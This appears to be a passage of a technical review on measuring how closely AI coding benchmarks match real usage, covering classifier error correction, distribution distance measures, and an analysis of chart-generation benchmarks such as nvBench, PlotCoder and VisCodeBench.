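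One name can also correspond to several attributes. In Matplotlib, `plot(x, 'go')` draws green circles, because "g" stands for green and "o" for a circle. The table lists that short code under both color and marker style. Conversely, a title in ChartJS has two settings, one that holds the text and another that switches the title on. Both are in the title row, and Nguyen and colleagues count settings, so a programmer who writes both adds two to the count for a single title.

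Default settings cause a less visible error, because they differ between libraries and leave no trace in the code. Vega-Lite normally labels an axis with the name of the data column, whereas Matplotlib leaves it blank. A programmer could write a line of Matplotlib to add the same x-axis title that Vega-Lite adds by default, but only the Matplotlib title would be counted. Comparing finished images would solve this, but images are much harder to analyze than code.

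A missing match may mean only that a tool lacks a feature, not that programmers have no use for it. ChartJS has no built-in histogram or setting for histogram bins, so the table lists the setting as "not found" and the frequency chart shows 0.0%. JavaScript programmers who want a histogram in ChartJS have to group the data themselves and draw the result as an ordinary bar chart.

Opacity (how see-through a color is) is a similar case. Nguyen and colleagues report 0.0% for it in both ChartJS and Graphics, but programmers in both can set it by adding a fourth number to the color itself, which a count of parameter names misses.

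For a benchmark, "not found" is more informative. ChartDialogs has no way to request an x-axis title, so it can't test whether a system would add one correctly. Nguyen and colleagues sometimes compare each benchmark with the library it is based on, which reduces the risk of confusing these two situations.

### How classifier errors change a measured share

Even over thousands of labels, a model's mistakes cancel out only if it wrongly adds as many items to a category as it wrongly leaves out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages ask for documentation. A model recognizes 80 of them but also puts the documentation label on 90 of the other 900 messages. It labels 89% of all messages correctly, yet its labels give a documentation share of 17% when the true share is 10%.

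If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards. The model's hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, so

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)
= (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%)
= 10%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings in language models, corrects its reported shares with the same formula.

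The model's error rates have to be estimated from messages labeled by people. Suppose someone labels 200 of the 1,000 messages, chosen at random, and finds 20 requests for documentation. The model recognized 16 of those 20 (80%) and mislabeled 18 of the other 180 as requests for documentation (10%). These are the percentages used in the formula.

However, the result is sensitive to chance. If the sample had included 23 false alarms instead of 18, the corrected share would have been 6.3%. In this example, the formula is less precise than ignoring the model and reporting that 20 of the 200 hand-labeled messages, or 10%, were about documentation.

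A different calculation makes better use of a random sample. The model put the documentation label on 34 of the 200 messages, and 16 of those labels were right. Among the 166 messages without the label, 4 were about documentation after all. Applying these proportions to the full set gives

17% × 16/34 + 83% × 4/166 = 8% + 2% = 10%

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of UK police records, corrected its results in much this way. Reviewers checked 250 passages by hand, and the researchers used the error rates from that review to relabel all 3,850 passages. They repeated this 10,000 times with resampled reviews to see how much the results varied. The ranges were still wide, particularly for the rarer categories.

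Rare categories are hard to measure because even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false detections than true ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up 0.1% of a collection. If a model finds 90% of that content and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its detections are wrong and the measured share is 90% too high.

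*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents the two-category correction as a matrix of how often each true label receives each assigned label. The same approach extends to more categories, but a list of 16 intents has 240 separate error rates to estimate.

A gap analysis depends most on whether the error rates are the same for the benchmark and the real messages. Equal error rates make an existing gap look smaller but can't create one. Suppose a benchmark has no documentation tasks. The model from the example would still label 10% of the benchmark's tasks as documentation, compared with 17% of the real messages, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would look like 7.

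Unequal false-alarm rates can make a benchmark seem to differ from real use when it doesn't. If a second model with a 2% false-alarm rate labeled a benchmark in which documentation actually made up 10% of tasks, it would report about 9.8%, and the benchmark would seem to fall 7 points short of real use. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur acknowledge that their model may have mislabeled some tasks. One of their safeguards, reporting only the overall share of each category, doesn't protect against this kind of error. Their other safeguard, checking by hand the cases that directly support a finding, is more useful.

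A hand-labeled sample of real requests can't be assumed to correct a model's labeling errors on benchmark tasks, or the reverse. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the methods that make the fewest assumptions about a model's mistakes need a new random sample for each application. A gap analysis would therefore need one sample of real requests and another of benchmark tasks. The benchmark sample may be easy to get, because the two benchmarks that Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined have only 213 tasks in total, few enough for people to label them all.

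## How is the distance between a benchmark and real use calculated?

Researchers sort the benchmark and the field data into the same categories and count each category in both. To turn these counts into a distance, they have to decide what to divide each count by and which formula to use. Either choice can make the same benchmark look close to real use or far from it.

### What to divide by

Nguyen and colleagues calculate how common a chart attribute is in two ways. The first is its share of all the settings in a collection of code:

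share of settings = k / n

An attribute's share is k/n, where k is the number of times that programs set that attribute and n is the number of times that they set any attribute. In Matplotlib code from notebooks, fill color has a share of 11.2% and the chart title has 8.5%. The shares of all the attributes add up to about 100%, so they form a distribution, as the shares of different chart types do.

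The number of bins in a histogram, which controls how finely it divides the data, has a share of only 1.0%. A benchmark builder might conclude that hardly anyone cares about bins. But programmers can set them only when they draw a histogram, and most charts aren't histograms. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculate how often programmers set an attribute when they have the chance. For attributes that belong to one kind of function, such as bins, the formula is

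rate per call = k / p

where p is the number of calls to the functions that accept the attribute. A title belongs to the chart as a whole, so for attributes like that they count programs instead:

rate per program = g / z

where g is the number of programs that set the attribute and z is the number of programs in the collection. Notebook programmers set the bins in 72.8% of the calls that draw histograms. Only 44.2% of notebook programs set a title, even though titles have more than eight times the share of settings. Bins have a low share because histograms are uncommon, and a builder who left them out would be omitting something that people nearly always specify when it applies.

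Rates don't add up to 100%, so they can't be used in formulas that compare distributions. They can also be erratic for rare attributes. The rate for cap style, the shape of a line's ends, is 0.0% in notebooks and 100.0% in ordinary Python files. Programmers' habits are unlikely to differ that much between the two, and both figures probably rest on very few calls.

### One chart mix, three measures

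To compare the three usual measures, suppose that half the charts in public code are line charts, while most of the charts in a benchmark are bar charts.

| Chart type | Public code | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 50% | 10% |
| Scatter | 25% | 10% |
| Bar | 25% | 80% |

**Spearman's rank correlation** compares only the order of the categories. In public code, line charts rank first, and scatter plots and bar charts tie for second and third place, so each gets the average rank of 2.5. In the benchmark, bar charts rank first and the other two get 2.5. Spearman's ρ (rho) is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

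ρ = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

where rᵢ and sᵢ are the two ranks of category i, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, which are both 2 here. The top of the fraction is

(−1 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × −1) = −0.75

and the bottom is 1.5, so ρ = −0.5. A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Many textbooks give a shorter formula that works only when there are no ties. In this example it would produce −0.125.

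**Total variation distance** uses the sizes of the shares:

TV = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.40 + 0.15 + 0.55) = 0.55

where pᵢ is a category's share in public code and qᵢ its share in the benchmark. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how compressing a language model changes its output, describes this measure as the smallest fraction of one distribution that has to move to produce the other. If the benchmark has 100 tasks, its builder would have to replace 55 bar charts, 40 of them with line charts and 15 with scatter plots. The formula halves the sum because each replacement changes two categories.

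**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. The midpoint m is 30% line charts, 17.5% scatter plots and 52.5% bar charts. The formula is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)
= ½ (0.230) + ½ (0.247)
≈ 0.24 bits

Comparing p directly with q in this way would mean dividing by zero whenever the benchmark lacked a category that people use. The midpoint avoids this because it includes every category found in either distribution.

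*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains what the result means. If someone flips a coin to choose between public code and the benchmark, then picks one chart from that source to show you, you start with one bit of uncertainty about where the chart came from. A line chart has an 83% chance of being from public code, and a bar chart has a 76% chance of being from the benchmark. On average, seeing the chart removes 0.24 bits of your uncertainty. If the two sources had no chart types in common, one chart would always reveal its source, and the divergence would be 1 bit.

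Total variation distance can be explained with the same guessing game. If you always guessed the likelier source, you would be right 77.5% of the time, which is ½ × (1 + 0.55), where 0.55 is the total variation distance. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but their values aren't interchangeable, since 0.55 here describes the same gap as 0.24 on the other measure.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose instead that the shares in public code are 50%, 30% and 20%, and those in the benchmark are 90%, 6% and 4%. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the total variation distance is 0.40, and the benchmark tests the two less common types at only a fifth of their real frequency. Conversely, if the shares are 35%, 33% and 32% in public code and 32%, 33% and 35% in the benchmark, the rank correlation is −1 but the total variation distance is 0.03.

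Rank correlation is therefore a poor choice for comparing a few chart types, but it suits the 62 attributes in Nguyen and colleagues' study better. Quirks of the libraries, such as the two ChartJS settings for one title, affect the exact shares more than the order. Rank correlation also works with rates, unlike the other two measures.

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence differ mainly in how they treat categories that are nearly or completely missing. Changing a 50/50 mix to 60/40 and changing a 90/10 mix to 100/0 both give a total variation distance of 0.10. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.007 bits in the first case and 0.052 bits in the second, about seven times as much. A researcher who thinks it is especially bad to leave out a kind of task has a reason to prefer the divergence.

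All three measures give the same result if the benchmark and the field data are swapped. So they can't show whether a benchmark omits a fifth of what people do or whether a fifth of its tasks are things nobody does. Readers need the shares themselves to tell which.

### A score for whole conversations

A conversation with a coding agent has an order as well as a mix. A developer might ask for a feature, then ask how some existing code works, then request a review. Slinko and colleagues designed the TaskFlow Alignment Score to include this. It combines three comparisons between a benchmark and a target, which is the set of real conversations that the benchmark should resemble:

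- Session length is the number of messages from the user, in seven groups (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6–10, and 11 or more).
- Task type is the intent of each message. The score uses 13 of the 16 intents and leaves out greetings, questions about the assistant itself and a leftover category, because nobody can turn these into tasks on a code repository.
- Transitions are pairs of consecutive intents, such as a bug fix followed by a code review. They also record how sessions begin and end.

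For each comparison, the similarity S is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The score is the geometric mean of the three similarities, multiplied by 100:

score = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transitions)^(1/3)

Slinko and colleagues tried this on 700 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bug fixes and feature requests. They split each request into three successive messages, which gave similarities of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582. The cube root of their product is 0.596, so the score is 59.6.

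An ordinary average would have been almost the same, at 60.4. The geometric mean differs much more from an ordinary average when one similarity is very low. Before the split, every task was a single message, while the target included only sessions with at least three messages, so the length similarity was zero. That made the whole score zero, regardless of how well the task types matched.

That zero depends heavily on the choice of target. The target includes only sessions with three or more messages, which made up 33% of those Slinko and colleagues collected; 50.9% had just one message. If the target had included every session, the length similarity of the unsplit tasks would have been about 0.70. Slinko and colleagues say that the filter is part of the target's definition, and that anyone who reports the score should also report its three components.

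The length comparison also shows a limit of the divergence, which treats all categories as equally different. If every session in a benchmark had three messages, the benchmark would be just as far from a target where every session had four as from one where every session had 11 or more.

### Zeros and categories

Rank correlation can be very misleading when many categories have a count of zero. Suppose the comparison of line, scatter and bar charts also included seven other types, such as pie charts and maps, that appear in neither the public code nor the benchmark. All seven would tie for last place in both lists, which would raise the rank correlation from −0.5 to 0.96. The other two measures would not change.

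A benchmark can also get a high rank correlation when many of its own frequencies are zero. If programmers use ten attributes with ten different frequencies and a benchmark covers only the two most common ones, in the right order, the rank correlation is still 0.70. This matters for chart benchmarks because nvBench, one of the three that Nguyen and colleagues examined, sets only a handful of the 62 attributes. It helps to report how many categories a benchmark leaves out alongside any rank correlation.

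The other two measures depend on how broad the categories are. Combining scatter plots and bar charts into one category in the invented chart mix would lower the total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.40. Merging categories never increases either measure, so almost any benchmark will look realistic if the categories are broad enough.

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 281 tasks built from employees' sessions with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can edit files and run commands. When the tasks were sorted into five broad types, their divergence from the 76,155 original sessions was 0.029 bits. A separate comparison with the same sessions, using categories meant to cover other benchmarks as well, gave a divergence of 0.146 bits. The second figure is five times the first, most likely because the categories differed.

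Sometimes the categories don't suit a benchmark. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, received the maximum distance of 1.000 on both measures in Lv and colleagues' comparison. They explain that the categories were designed around OpenClaw and that WebArena's tasks shared none with the OpenClaw sessions, but that this doesn't make the tasks unrealistic. A distance of 1 may mean that the categories don't apply, so it's worth checking them before drawing a conclusion about the benchmark.

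### Small benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks have only one or two hundred tasks, so chance can have a noticeable effect on their task mix. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) describes one called CanItEdit, which has 105 problems. If 26% of 105 tasks are of some kind, the standard error of that share is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 105) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percentage points. CanItEdit has two versions of each instruction, one brief and one detailed, which makes 210 tasks in total. Using 210 in the formula would reduce the error to 3 points, but misleadingly, because both versions ask for the same change.

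The benchmark is a fixed set, and exactly 26% of it is of that kind, so in one sense there is no error. The standard error helps in judging whether a gap between the benchmark and real use could be due to chance. If the share in real use were 20%, a random sample of 105 real tasks could easily have a share of 26%, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if the share in real use were 40%.

Chance also makes measured distances too large on average, because a random sample usually differs somewhat from the distribution it came from, and a distance can't be negative. In the invented example, a builder who picked 20 charts at random from the public code would get an average total variation distance of 0.12, even though the selection was unbiased. With 100 charts, the average would be about 0.05.

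*Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) analyzes the same problem for Jensen-Shannon divergence. The excess is roughly proportional to the number of different categories observed divided by the sample size. Transitions are especially vulnerable because 13 intents allow about 200 possible transitions, most of them rare.

Researchers usually estimate such errors with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from their own data to see how much the result varies. For conversations, Slinko and colleagues advise drawing whole sessions, since the messages within a session depend on each other.

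### How far is far?

Even an accurate distance is hard to interpret by itself. To judge whether a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.24 bits is large, researchers need to compare it with another distance, such as the one between two sets of field data.

Linguists faced this problem when comparing large collections of text. In *Corpus Similarity and Homogeneity via Word Frequency*, Kilgarriff and Salkie (1996) argued that the similarity of two collections is meaningful only relative to how varied each one is. They proposed repeatedly splitting a collection into random halves and measuring the difference between them. The typical difference is what to expect between samples from the same source.

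Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *GEMCo*, applied this idea to counseling by email. They had 124 real conversations that they couldn't publish, so they created 86 publishable ones, some written by counselors and some acted out with trained students. Random halves of the real conversations differed by 0.0016 bits on average in the mix of methods counselors used. The created conversations differed from the real ones by 0.0035 bits, which was a larger difference than in 96% of the random splits, so the gap probably wasn't due to chance alone.

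Steigerwald and colleagues also compared the real conversations with two existing English-language collections of counseling and emotional support, which were 0.27 and 0.31 bits away. On the same basis, with the text divided more coarsely, their own collection was 0.020 bits away. Having a reference point at each end of the scale let them conclude that the difference was real but small.

A reference distance, such as how much groups of people differ from each other, can change how a result is interpreted, but it is valid only for the categories used to measure it. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares labels from a group of language models with labels from people. The total variation distance between them was 0.49. Groups of people differed from each other by 0.45, and randomized labels were 0.75 away from the human ones, so the models were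 nearly as close to people as people were to each other. With broader labels, the models' distance fell to 0.32, but the distance between people fell to 0.19, so the models looked worse by comparison.

The distance between random halves of a very large collection is too strict a baseline. Two halves of several hundred thousand chart programs would be almost identical, and almost any benchmark would be further from the collection than the halves are from each other. Comparing field data from different places or times gives a more useful baseline. Nguyen and colleagues' rank correlations between real collections of chart code were mostly above 0.7, but those involving ChartJS were around 0.5. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.5 with Matplotlib code would be about as close to it as real ChartJS code is.

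For a benchmark that is supposed to represent a single product, ordinary change in usage over time is a better comparison. Lv and colleagues collected a second set of OpenClaw sessions from a later period. The mix of task types differed between the two periods by 0.014 or 0.021 bits, depending on how much filtering they did. Measured by the same five task types, their benchmark differed from its source by 0.029 bits, only slightly more than the users' later requests did. Because usage changes like this, Slinko and colleagues recommend labeling every target with the date it was measured.

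## Do chart-making benchmarks test the charts people make?

Nguyen and colleagues published their comparison of text-to-vis benchmarks with public code in November 2024. Two of the three benchmarks, nvBench and ChartDialogs, have a very different mix of charts and settings from the code people write. The third, PlotCoder, resembles that code closely. All three date from 2020 or 2021, so the results describe an early generation of benchmarks. In 2026 the same group released VisCodeBench, which they designed to match real use.

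The field data for the 2024 study consisted of 849,801 programs that use Matplotlib, 6,721 that use R's Graphics library, 2,714 ChartJS charts and 1,093 Vega-Lite charts. The benchmark data consisted of 97,706 samples from PlotCoder, 7,241 from nvBench and 3,284 from ChartDialogs.

### Where the benchmarks' tasks came from

Luo, Tang and Li (2021) built *nvBench* by converting an existing benchmark, Spider, instead of collecting requests. De Vries and colleagues had criticized Spider's database questions because the students who wrote them didn't want the answers. Each question comes with a matching database query. A program edited the queries, adding chart types and sometimes removing parts, and a trained filter discarded unreadable results, such as bar charts with several hundred bars. The program then reworded each question to fit its chart, with human help where it had removed part of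 the query. This produced 25,750 pairs of requests and charts. One request contains two conditions for selecting payments, followed by the instruction to "count them by a line chart".

Luo and colleagues had 23 experts and 312 crowd workers check the results, and the experts considered 86.9% of the pairs well matched. But a request can match its chart even if nobody would make that request. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work include more requests from real users.

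The language in *CHARTDIALOGS* (Shao and Nakashole, 2020) is more natural because people wrote every request, but they were describing randomly generated charts that they didn't need. A program picked settings such as line style and pie radius at random and drew the target charts. In each pair of crowd workers, one could see the target chart and described it in writing, while the other adjusted a working chart through a panel of controls. They exchanged messages until the charts matched.

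PlotCoder is a model that Chen, Gong and colleagues trained on notebooks from GitHub (*PLOTCODER*, 2021), but Nguyen and colleagues use the name for the dataset. In each task, the model gets the text above a chart in a notebook and some of the earlier code, and has to write the code that draws the chart. The test problems come mainly from homework and exams. One example asks for a histogram of people's ages and specifies the labels for both axes.

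### Too many bars, too few scatter plots

Bar charts (including histograms) make up more than 80% of nvBench, and the other common types make up about 7% each. Nguyen and colleagues found that the mix of chart types is very different in public Vega-Lite code, which is the closest comparison because nvBench uses the same charting language. A system's score on nvBench therefore mostly reflects how well it draws bar charts.

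The tables behind nvBench probably explain much of this. About 69% of their columns contain categories, such as payment types, and only 20% contain quantities. A bar chart can be made from one column of categories by counting the rows in each, but a scatter plot needs two columns of quantities.

ChartDialogs tasks are spread more evenly over chart types than the charts in public Matplotlib code. The benchmark has a smaller share of scatter plots and larger shares of pie charts, contour plots and stream plots (which show the direction of a flow). Shao and Nakashole report that 16% of the messages concern stream plots and only 3% concern scatter plots. They deliberately chose uneven shares, partly to see whether a system could learn a chart type from few examples.

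Benchmarks have good reason to include rare chart types more often than people make them. PlotCoder's mix of types is close to that of public code, so the larger of its two test sets has only 13 pie charts among 894 problems. The best version of the model identified the chart type for 8 of the 13, and one more success would have raised its score on pie charts by 8 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the overall mix to the intended users and testing rare types separately.

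### Settings that people use and the benchmarks leave out

The gap is wider for attributes, the chart properties in the mapping table that Nguyen and colleagues built. PlotCoder's rank correlation with the collections of public code ranges from 0.7 to 0.9. ChartDialogs correlates only weakly with Matplotlib code, as does nvBench with Vega-Lite code. These are some of the attributes that account for the difference, as shares of all the settings in each collection:

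| Attribute | Matplotlib notebooks | Vega-Lite code | ChartDialogs | nvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart title | 8.5% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Figure size | 8.3% | 14.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Whether to show a legend | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tick labels | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Several charts in one figure | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opacity | 2.4% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Axis limits | 2.3% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
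| Histogram bins | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0% |

A system could do well on both benchmarks without ever giving a chart a title or changing the range of an axis.

ChartDialogs covers many chart settings, but programmers rarely change many of them. Its workers set the color of grid lines in 43.3% of the cases where they could, compared with 0.7% in notebooks. Random selection made such requests common, while most programmers accept the default. Other settings are underrepresented. Programmers specify the number of decimals in 74.2% of the notebook pie charts where they can, but ChartDialogs workers did so in only 22.6%. Nguyen and colleagues compared how often people set each attribute when they could, and found that the correlation with public code was below 0.1 for ChartDialogs and above 0.8 for PlotCoder.

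The correlation for nvBench needs more careful reading. It sets only about five of the 62 attributes at all, and the titles of the two axes account for 91.6% of its settings. The remaining 57 or so attributes tie for last place, which limits how high the correlation can go. Suppose the five were also the five most common attributes in public code, in exactly the right order, and no two attributes in public code were equally common. The correlation would then be

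ρ = √[1 − (m³ − m) / (n³ − n)] = √[1 − (57³ − 57) / (62³ − 62)] ≈ 0.47

where n is the number of attributes and m is the number that the benchmark never sets. Ties among the rarest attributes in public code would raise this ceiling only slightly. A weak correlation was therefore certain before anyone compared the order of the five, and it adds little to the plainer fact that nvBench leaves out more than 90% of the attributes. That omission follows from its construction, because a database query specifies which data to fetch and has no place for colors or titles.

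The collections of real code also differ from each other, and ChartJS code matches the rest only moderately. Outline color makes up 13.9% of the settings in ChartJS code but 0.6% in Matplotlib notebooks. Some of this difference comes from the libraries themselves, and some may come from their users, since people use ChartJS to put charts on web pages. Even a benchmark that matched Matplotlib code perfectly would be a poor guide to how well a system makes charts for a website.

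### Simpler programs

Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many different functions and parameters an average program uses. They left out ChartDialogs, which has a fixed set of both.

| Source | Functions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib, Python files | 6.40 | 10.61 |
| Matplotlib, notebooks | 6.19 | 10.54 |
| PlotCoder | 4.05 | 6.03 |
| Graphics | 3.20 | 13.82 |
| ChartJS | 6.51 | 12.08 |
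| Vega-Lite | 10.73 | 19.27 |
| nvBench | 4.59 | 10.02 |

The programs in nvBench have fewer than half as many functions as real Vega-Lite code and about half as many parameters. The comparison is fairly direct because both are chart descriptions in the same language.

The difference between PlotCoder and notebooks is less convincing. A PlotCoder task covers one chart-drawing step, but the study counted whole files of public code, and a notebook has about 17 calls to chart functions on average. An analyst who draws a histogram and then a scatter plot in one notebook will use more functions than either chart needs. PlotCoder's numbers are also hard to reconcile. The study lists 254,251 functions in 97,706 samples, or 2.6 per sample, but the table gives an average of 4.05 different functions. That average probably leaves some samples out.

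### How much PlotCoder's match is worth

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that PlotCoder is the only one of the three that reflects real use. Some agreement between PlotCoder and the public code was to be expected, since both come from GitHub. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that nobody can run PlotCoder's code as it stands, because PlotCoder doesn't include the data for its charts or the versions of the libraries the code needs. A tester therefore can't see whether the chart is what the user wanted.

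PlotCoder's scoring is also a problem because it ignores titles, colors and legends. Chen and colleagues compare only the chart type and the data shown in the model's answer with those in the original program. They reasonably leave out everything else because the requests rarely specify it. When they trained models on the full code, fewer than 5% of the answers matched the original exactly. The correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 is therefore based on attributes that appear in the benchmark's code but don't affect the score.

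The match is also based mostly on training data. Chen and colleagues list 40,797 samples, of which 942 are test problems. It is unclear why Nguyen and colleagues have more than twice as many samples. The test problems are similar to the training data, at least in their mix of chart types. Using Chen and colleagues' six categories, the total variation distance between the larger test set and the training data is about 0.03.

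The 2024 study shows that nvBench and ChartDialogs leave much of ordinary chart-making untested, so a high score on either gives no information about the untested parts. The study also states that success on existing benchmarks doesn't mean a system is useful, but its evidence doesn't go that far, because the researchers compared tasks and didn't test any systems or ask any users.

### Benchmarks since 2021

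Newer chart benchmarks have corrected some of these faults. *nvBench 2.0* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the unnaturally precise requests in the original nvBench. In one example, a user asks for the "gross" of comedy and action movies by year. "Gross" could mean worldwide or local earnings, and either a line chart or a bar chart could suit the request, so the benchmark accepts several answers. However, a program inserted the ambiguities and a language model wrote the requests, using the same 780 tables as nvBench.

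*Text2Vis* (Rahman, Laskar and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be varied and difficult. Three of the researchers wrote 600 requests, and language models wrote another 1,624 based on them. Removing weak examples left 1,985 tasks covering more than 20 chart types, mostly with real data tables. The researchers, with help from GPT-4o, rated 70% of the tasks as hard or extra hard. GPT-4o passed only 26% of the tasks when it answered directly and 42% when it could revise its work after feedback. A data scientist may well make requests like these, but a set chosen for difficulty is little evidence of how often people make them.

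*RealChart2Code* (2026) describes its mix of 50 chart types as reflecting how often each occurs in practice, with line charts, scatter plots and bar charts among the most frequent. Those three are also the most common types in Matplotlib notebooks, but their shares in the benchmark could still differ greatly from their shares in the notebooks.

### VisCodeBench

Nguyen, Elton and colleagues (2026), in *VisCodeBench*, tried to avoid invented charts altogether. Their 2,672 tasks come from three places:

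- Coursework (843 tasks). The researchers searched The Stack for notebooks with "solution" in the file name. They picked 5,000 at random, fetched the data files and kept the notebooks that ran without errors within a minute. GPT-4o then looked for requests in the text above each chart, and people checked the results.
- Research papers (805 tasks). Authors of computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work, sent in charts with the code and data behind them.
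- Our World in Data (1,024 tasks). The charts come from articles on this website, which covers global issues such as population and health. The site draws its charts with its own software, so these tasks have reference images and data points but no reference code.

Running the notebooks solves the main practical problem with PlotCoder, since a tester can compare the finished charts.

The group then repeated its 2024 analysis, using Matplotlib notebooks as the field data. The rank correlation over the 62 attributes was above 0.91 for both coursework and research papers. Line charts were the most common type in all three collections, at roughly 40% to 50% of the total, followed by scatter plots at 20% to 30%. Heatmaps made up 6% of the charts in public notebooks but were rare in the benchmark.

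Coursework code was similar in complexity to code in public notebooks, with 6.39 functions and 9.18 parameters per program, compared with 6.19 and 10.54 in the notebooks. The research code was considerably more complex, with 9.20 functions and 17.32 parameters.

The comparison with newer benchmarks also counts functions from Pandas and Seaborn, two other Python libraries that can draw charts, so its figures are higher:

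| Benchmark | Test tasks | Chart types | Charts per figure | Functions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nvBench 2.0 | 751 | 6 | 1.00 | 4.94 | 5.54 |
| MatPlotBench | 100 | 13 | 1.55 | – | – |
| Text2Vis | 1,985 | 20 | 1.15 | 9.02 | 14.20 |
| VisCodeBench: coursework | 843 | 18 | 1.96 | 10.34 | 15.61 |
| VisCodeBench: research papers | 805 | 21 | 2.54 | 10.54 | 20.37 |
| VisCodeBench: Our World in Data | 1,024 | 6 | 1.15 | – | – |

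VisCodeBench is far more complex than nvBench 2.0 and somewhat more complex than Text2Vis. But complexity is weak evidence of realism, because ChartX, a benchmark for which language models generated the data, requests and code, averages 16.03 parameters, slightly more than the coursework that people wrote. The attribute correlations would be a better test, but the group reports them only for its own benchmark, so Text2Vis might match public code just as well.

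### How independent is the match?

The coursework tasks and the field data both come from notebooks in The Stack, so their correlation of more than 0.91 has the same weakness as PlotCoder's match with GitHub. It shows that notebooks with "solution" in their names are typical of public notebooks, many of which may be coursework themselves. The requests are also mostly assignment instructions, written to teach or test students by people who didn't need the chart.

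The research papers are a more independent source, so their correlation is the stronger result. However, the charts come from a small, self-selected group. The researchers emailed 31,520 first authors and received charts from 848 of them, a response rate of 2.69%. The rate was 5.3% in the first round, which went to authors in language processing, and 2.1% in the second, which covered other areas of computer science. Authors with tidy code and shareable data were probably more likely to reply, and they chose which charts to send. The team then kept 805 of the 1,151 charts, selecting for Python code that involved substantial data processing, which probably explains part of the extra complexity.

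A high rank correlation can also hide sizable differences. The titles of the chart and its two axes account for 25.9% of settings in public notebooks but only 9.5% in the research code, perhaps partly because papers describe their charts in captions. That gap alone makes the total variation distance at least 0.16. The 62 attributes can still rank in a very similar order, because many of them are rare in both sets of code.

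Our World in Data supplies 38% of the tasks and nearly all of the benchmark's maps, but the researchers had no code to compare for this source. These tasks are realistic in that someone published each chart for readers, but it is unknown how closely they match what people ask AI systems to draw.

### What the systems got right

Nguyen and colleagues tested five language models with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both coding agents, and with LIDA, a system designed for charts. Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote code that ran and produced a chart for nearly every task, and 90% to 97% of their charts were the right type, depending on the source of the tasks. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that can run on a single computer, completed only 60% to 76% of the tasks.

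Showing the right data was harder. The researchers recorded the position of every point, bar and line in the generated chart and scored how closely these matched the original, with 1 being a perfect match.

| System and model | Coursework | Research papers | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Claude Code, Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
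| LIDA, GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

The best score on any source is 0.81. The researchers call Our World in Data the hardest source by this measure because its best score is 0.69, but the best score on coursework is almost the same, at 0.70. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Opus 4.7, so these scores understate what current systems can do.

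A similarity of 0.69 doesn't mean that 31% of the chart is wrong. Two experts rated 200 pairs of charts by eye, and their ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.56 and 0.42. The experts' ratings were usually higher than the automatic score, probably because they couldn't see small errors in a dense scatter plot. Whether such errors matter depends on the purpose of the chart.

The wording of the request also had a large effect on coursework scores. GPT-5 wrote a second version of every request, and the team tested Codex with GPT-5 on both versions. With the new wording, data similarity on coursework rose from 0.61 to 0.87, and a separate correctness score assigned by a language model rose from 70 to 86 out of 100. On research papers, similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.81 and correctness from 72 to 77. On Our World in Data, similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.66.

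Nguyen and colleagues conclude that explicit machine-written requests can inflate scores and that human requests are a more realistic test. But only the coursework requests were human from the start. For the other two sources, GPT-5 wrote the first draft and experts revised it, which could explain why a fully machine-written version made so little difference for those sources. The team had asked the paper authors for their own requests, but many were too abstract or seemed to come from a language model.

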